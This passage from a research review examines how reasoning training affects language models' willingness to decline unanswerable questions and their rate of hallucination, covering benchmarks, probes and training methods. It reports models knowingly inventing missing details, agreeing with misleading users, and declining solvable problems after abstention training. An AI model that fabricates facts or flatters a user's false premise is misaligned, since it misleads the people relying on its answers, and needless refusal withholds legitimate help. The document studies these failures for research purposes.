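The reward explains much of the loss, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. Shi and colleagues changed this by replacing 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote by altering the originals. On these problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table gives average percentages, calculated from their results, for three sets of unanswerable questions and five mathematics tests.

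| Model | Declined, ordinary training | Declined, with 10% unanswerable | Mathematics, ordinary training | Mathematics, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 83 | 52.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6 | 91 | 53.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 75 | 33.8 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5 | 13 | 49.4 | 47.2 |

The mixture restored abstention in the three larger models but lowered their accuracy on solvable problems by 2.0 to 3.6 points. The three Qwen models' accuracy did not fall on MATH500. The largest drops, of up to 10 points, were on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. Over-refusal can't explain all of these drops, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 10 points on AMC23 while still declining almost no math problems of any kind.

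After training only on mathematics, the larger models also learned to decline 70 to 99 per cent of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. The study did not include a matching set of answerable factual questions, so it is unclear whether the models also started declining questions they could answer.

How much accuracy the mixture costs should depend on how well a model can recognise an unanswerable problem. Suppose the model judges that a problem has a probability u of being unanswerable, and that it would solve a solvable version with probability p. Answering then pays better than declining when

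$$(1-u)\,p > u, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{u}{1-u}$$

A model that can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones can only set u to the unanswerable share of its training data. If that share is 10 per cent, the model should decline any problem it has less than an 11 per cent chance of solving, and at 50 per cent it should decline every problem. A model that recognises unanswerable problems reliably would lose little in either case.

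When Shi and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable problems to 50 per cent, average accuracy fell from about 55 to 45 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from about 36 to 25 per cent for Llama. Part of the drop may come from less practice on solvable problems, which the unanswerable ones replaced. Faulty labels may also contribute. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 13 per cent of o3-mini's altered problems were unsuitable, and any that still had an answer would train the model to decline a solvable problem.

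### Abstention across many kinds of question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of questions. It draws more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including false premises, facts that have changed since training and requests with missing details. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Any reply that avoids a definite answer counts as abstention, including one that asks for the weight.

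Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the chat models they were built from. The comparison paired s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science questions, which their training emphasised. Both had learned to reason by imitating written solutions, so the decline is not specific to reinforcement learning.

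Tülu 3's developers released models from each stage of training, so changes in abstention can be traced to particular stages. Abstention generally improved during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On questions with missing context, however, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few such questions.

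Letting s1.1-32B reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 raised its accuracy but not its abstention, which stayed level on altered GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

A system prompt that described when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. At least part of the 24 per cent drop must therefore be a change in default behaviour rather than a lost ability.

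### Recognising a problem and answering anyway

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined how five reasoning models reasoned about 1,000 of Shi and colleagues' unanswerable problems. They told the models to add no assumptions and to say "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. In some failures, the models invented the missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and calculated an answer from it. In the others, they kept going over the same reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. AbstentionBench forced a final answer after 4,000 tokens of reasoning, so it may have turned some failures of the second kind into false answers.

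The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model replied "I don't know" at one of the interruptions. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, it could also usually explain what was wrong, though the wording of the question was a strong hint.

The models' activations are better evidence because reading them involves no such hint. By the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier trained on the activations could tell answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80 per cent accuracy in most of the models. Liu, Liu and colleagues used this signal to monitor each model as it reasoned and prompt it to abstain when the problem appeared unanswerable. The table shows the results in percentages.

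| Model | Abstained, before | Abstained, after | Accuracy on solvable problems, before | Accuracy on solvable problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points, while accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points and rose slightly for Qwen3-8B. The method does not change the models' weights, so the models must already have been able to recognise many of these problems.

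The newer Qwen3 models also abstained more often without any intervention. On the simpler UMWP problems, Qwen3-8B abstained 80 per cent of the time and Qwen3-14B 82 per cent. Reasoning models can therefore learn to abstain. However, these results don't show how much more they would have abstained without reasoning training.

### What narrow reasoning training does to knowledge

A reasoning model may also get facts wrong that it previously got right. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a text-only benchmark of 9,448 questions, separates four kinds of error. Knowledge errors are false or outdated facts. Missing-knowledge errors occur when a model makes up an answer about something it can't know, such as a fictional person or an event after its training ended. The other two are faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions.

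They tested the Llama-3.1-8B base model, a version with general instruction training, and a version fine-tuned on worked solutions to GSM8K problems. The figures are percentage error rates.

| Kind of error | Basic model | Instruction training | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 43.2 | 38.6 | 67.0 |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
| Instructions | 35.3 | 33.8 | 61.9 |
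| Mathematical reasoning | 95.0 | 95.2 | 89.1 |

Reasoning training reduced mathematical errors by 5.9 points but increased knowledge errors by 23.9 points and instruction-following errors by 26.6. Damage this broad is more likely to come from fine-tuning on one narrow type of problem than from a specific conflict between reasoning and factual knowledge. Fine-tuning on short factual answers damaged arithmetic in much the same way.

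A comparison of 24 models is also evidence against a fixed trade-off between reasoning and knowledge. Models that ranked well on reasoning errors tended to rank well on knowledge errors, and this correlation was stronger than the one between knowledge errors and either of the other two kinds of error. It doesn't show that reasoning improves knowledge, since larger and better-trained models tend to do well at both.

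### Reasoning about images

Longer reasoning creates an additional problem for vision-language models, because it puts more of the model's own text between the image and the answer. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) compared eight multimodal reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were based on. On five tests of perception and hallucination, the reasoning models did worse at both sizes tested, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

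The researchers attribute this to attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. The reasoning models gave less weight to image tokens and more to the instructions, especially in the deeper layers. When the researchers lengthened the reasoning, the weight on the image fell further. In one example, a model correctly said that a gray wall was present when its reasoning was of normal length, but answered incorrectly when the reasoning was longer.

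This evidence is suggestive but doesn't establish a cause. Attention weights add up to 1, so the image's share will tend to shrink as text accumulates, whether or not the model still needs the image. The researchers also lengthened the reasoning by steering every layer along the difference between long and short chains of reasoning, and the steering itself could do harm.

Accuracy on both reasoning and perception tests generally rose and then fell as the models' reasoning got longer. It peaked at a longer reasoning length on MathVista than on MMHal-Bench. When the researchers kept the format of a reasoning stage but removed its content, the models did worse on both kinds of test.

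A score at a single length would miss this pattern. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore test each model at several lengths and record its reasoning accuracy R and its perception accuracy H. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the results by R and calculate the area under the curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_i \frac{(R_{i+1}-R_i)(H_i+H_{i+1})}{2}$$

Suppose the rescaled values of R and H at three lengths are (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The area is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. If perception fell in a straight line as reasoning improved, the area would be 0.50. The higher value means the model can gain much of its reasoning ability before its perception suffers badly.

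They calculated the score on RH-Bench, a set of 500 reasoning and 500 perception questions drawn from existing tests. The table shows five of the nine models they list, with accuracy in percent at ordinary length.

| Model | Training examples | Perception | Reasoning | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1-3B | 83,000 | 52.8 | 45.6 | 0.53 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | 83,000 | 62.3 | 51.8 | 0.63 |
| MM-R1-7B | 6,000 | 60.3 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
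| ThinkLite-VL-7B | 70,000 | 63.3 | 50.4 | 0.52 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | 157,000 | 55.7 | 44.2 | 0.46 |

The cleanest evidence that model size helps comes from the two Ocean-R1 models, which were trained on the same data. More data did not reliably help. MM-R1, which was trained on only 6,000 mathematics examples, scored well above R1-OneVision, which had 26 times as many. Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that the type of data matters more than the amount, but they relied on published descriptions of existing models and did not retrain any, so other differences in training could explain the gap. For instance, R1-OneVision was first trained to imitate written solutions, while MM-R1 used only reinforcement learning.

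RH-AUC is also a poor measure of a model's overall accuracy. OpenVLThinker-7B scored 59.2 per cent on perception and 48.9 per cent on reasoning, both lower than ThinkLite's scores, yet it had a higher RH-AUC of 0.54. If researchers rescale each model's results separately, a drop in perception from 60 to 59 per cent looks the same as one from 60 to 30. They therefore need to report the underlying accuracies alongside the RH-AUC.

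### Newer models on UniHall

In August 2026, Zhou, Song and colleagues compared later models on UniHall, their benchmark of 2,170 questions about images (*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*). They concluded that stronger reasoning does not guarantee fewer hallucinations, citing GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-8B, which both hallucinated more than their predecessors. They also use the term "alignment tax" for the invented details that can result from training a model to seem helpful.

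The full results are more mixed. The table gives hallucination rates as percentages of answers. The last two columns cover questions the model should have declined and questions that could lead it to agree with a misleading user.

| Model | All questions | Should have declined | Misleading user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 25.8 | 82.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.7 | 85.5 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8 | 88.0 | 11.5 |
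| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7 | 98.0 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.8 | 88.5 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2 | 86.5 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.4 | 84.5 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.0 | 86.0 | 34.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, thinking off | 37.5 | 90.5 | 22.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, thinking on | 37.0 | 98.0 | 26.0 |

The rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is about 40 questions, which is small enough that it could be chance. In *PRISM*, GPT-5.2 made fewer errors of each of the four kinds than GPT-5.1, so the ranking of these two models depends on the test. Both Gemini 3 models hallucinated less overall than the versions before them. MiMo-VL offers the closest comparison because the same weights run with and without a reasoning stage. Reasoning made almost no difference to its overall hallucination rate.

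Agreement with misleading users increased in all five pairs, although some of the increases are only a few questions out of about 200. InternVL3.5's developers released versions from different stages of training, and the 38-billion-parameter model showed a similar change. After its final stage of reinforcement learning, its overall hallucination rate was only 1.2 points higher than after instruction training, but its rate with misleading users had risen from 24.5 to 33.5 per cent. In the 30-billion-parameter model, that rate did not change.

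The overall score also penalises long answers, which are more likely to contain something that resembles a listed wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues split answers into separate claims, they found that Gemini was not much more likely to hallucinate than GPT. The major companies have all since released newer models, and these results can't show how those would perform.

### Hallucination training for multimodal reasoning models

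The most direct test of a trade-off is to train a multimodal reasoning model to hallucinate less and see whether it still reasons well. Two related teams have done the training. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) first checked where errors in captions come from. Final captions almost never contained invented objects when the model's reasoning had none, but most did when the reasoning contained them.

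Their method, C3PO, therefore trains the reasoning as well as the answer:

1. The model answers 20,000 questions about images, writing out its reasoning.
2. A separate program, LLMLingua-2, scores the importance of each token in the reasoning and removes the lowest 10 per cent. The model then trains on the shortened reasoning with its original answers.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B, corrects the reasoning with the image and a reference answer in view. The corrected reasoning and the reference answer become the preferred example.
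4. The trained model produces three rejected examples: its ordinary output, its output with 30 per cent of the image hidden, and its output when a prompt tells it to make things up.
5. Preference training favours the preferred example over each rejected one, first comparing the reasoning alone and then the reasoning and answer together. A further term stops the preferred example from becoming less likely than it was at the start.

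Kong, Fang and colleagues argue in *Reasoning Matters* (2026) that ordinary preference training on whole responses mainly improves the answer and neglects the reasoning. When they trained on pairs of responses with the same reasoning but different answers, the hallucination rate was about the same as with ordinary pairs.

Their alternative, RC-DPO, works as follows:

1. The model trains on 10,000 examples to write its reasoning in clear steps.
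2. For each new question, a search tries many possible next steps and follows the more promising ones further. A checker scores complete attempts on whether they match the image, make logical sense and reach the right answer. The best attempt supplies the good reasoning, c_w, and the good answer, a.
3. To make bad reasoning, c_l, the software takes an ordinary attempt and deletes the 20 per cent of tokens that pay most attention to the image.
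4. The model then trains on 5,000 examples with ordinary DPO plus an extra term, which has a weight of 0.1.

For a question and image x, the extra term is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(a \mid x, c_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, c_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x, c_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, c_l)}\right]\right)$$

The answer is the same in both fractions and only the reasoning before it changes, so the term teaches the model to depend on good reasoning when it answers. The model learns to write such reasoning from the ordinary DPO term.

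The table shows results for captions of 300 COCO photographs, in percentages.

| Method and model | Captions with an invented object, before | After | Invented share of mentions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3PO, R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 35.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| C3PO, MM-Eureka | 44.0 | 40.0 | 8.6 | 7.7 |
| C3PO, Orsta-R1 | 40.7 | 35.3 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| RC-DPO, R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 21.7 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
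| RC-DPO, MM-Eureka | 34.0 | 21.3 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| RC-DPO, ThinkLite-VL | 30.7 | 18.7 | 7.5 | 4.9 |

C3PO's gains are modest, with a change of five captions out of 300 on R1-Onevision. RC-DPO reduced the share of captions with an invented object much more, but some of that reduction may come from naming fewer objects. The main caption results in both papers omit coverage, but the two rates in the table give a rough estimate of how many objects each caption mentions. If invented objects are scattered at random across captions, the average number per caption is −ln(1 − s), where s is the share of captions that contain at least one. Dividing that average by the share of object mentions that are invented gives the average number of object mentions per caption.

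After RC-DPO, this estimate falls from about 6.0 to 3.9 mentions for R1-Onevision and from 5.5 to 4.4 for MM-Eureka. After C3PO, R1-Onevision's estimate rises slightly, from 5.6 to 5.8, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' report that descriptions became more detailed. RC-DPO did more than shorten the list of objects, because it also reduced the share of mentions that were false.

Both methods also raised accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions, partly by making the models say yes more often. On the adversarial questions, RC-DPO raised MM-Eureka's accuracy from 85.0 to 86.1 per cent. Judging from the accuracy and F1 scores, the model confirmed 79 per cent of the objects present, up from 74, but also 6.9 per cent of the absent ones, up from 4.2. R1-Onevision's improvement was more convincing, because it confirmed 6 per cent of absent objects instead of 22 and no fewer of those present. However,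 its accuracy before this training is uncertain, because Kong and colleagues measured it at 76.5 per cent and Fang and colleagues at 81.9.

The evidence on reasoning is more limited. Fang and colleagues tested general ability on one model, Orsta-R1, using MME's perception questions and MMBench, and report that C3PO generally preserved or improved its scores. Kong and colleagues say that RC-DPO improved general multimodal reasoning, based on MME, MMBench and two other tests of visual understanding, VMCBench and MMVP. These results are evidence against broad damage. But developers built these models to solve mathematics and science problems with images, and neither team included a test such as MathVista or MMMU, so they could have missed a loss of the ability that reasoning training added.

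### A conflict, missing examples or longer answers

The best-supported explanation for why models answer unanswerable questions is that the training data lacks such questions and the reward gives no credit for declining. Adding them changed behaviour quickly, in some models within 50 training steps. A 10 per cent share did little for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but when Shi and colleagues raised the share to 30 per cent, the model declined about 90 per cent of unanswerable questions and its accuracy on solvable problems stayed close to its best level. This suggests that learning to abstain does not necessarily reduce reasoning ability.

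Longer output explains only some errors. More claims leave more room for error, and an early mistake in the reasoning can carry through to the answer. But reasoning models also lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images, where the final answer is a single option. Removing the content of the reasoning also made perception worse, when it should have improved perception if length itself were the cause.

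A conflict may remain on hard problems. A model that keeps trying after several failures will solve more difficult problems, but it will also spend longer on impossible ones and be more likely to invent missing information. The model's internal signal separates solvable from impossible problems well but imperfectly, so the model will mistake some solvable problems for impossible ones. Such mistakes would produce about the same loss of accuracy as models showed when they learned or were prompted to abstain, usually between one and four points. For images, competition between the picture and a growing text is plausible, but the better results of the larger Ocean-R1 model suggest that any resulting loss in performance is not fixed.
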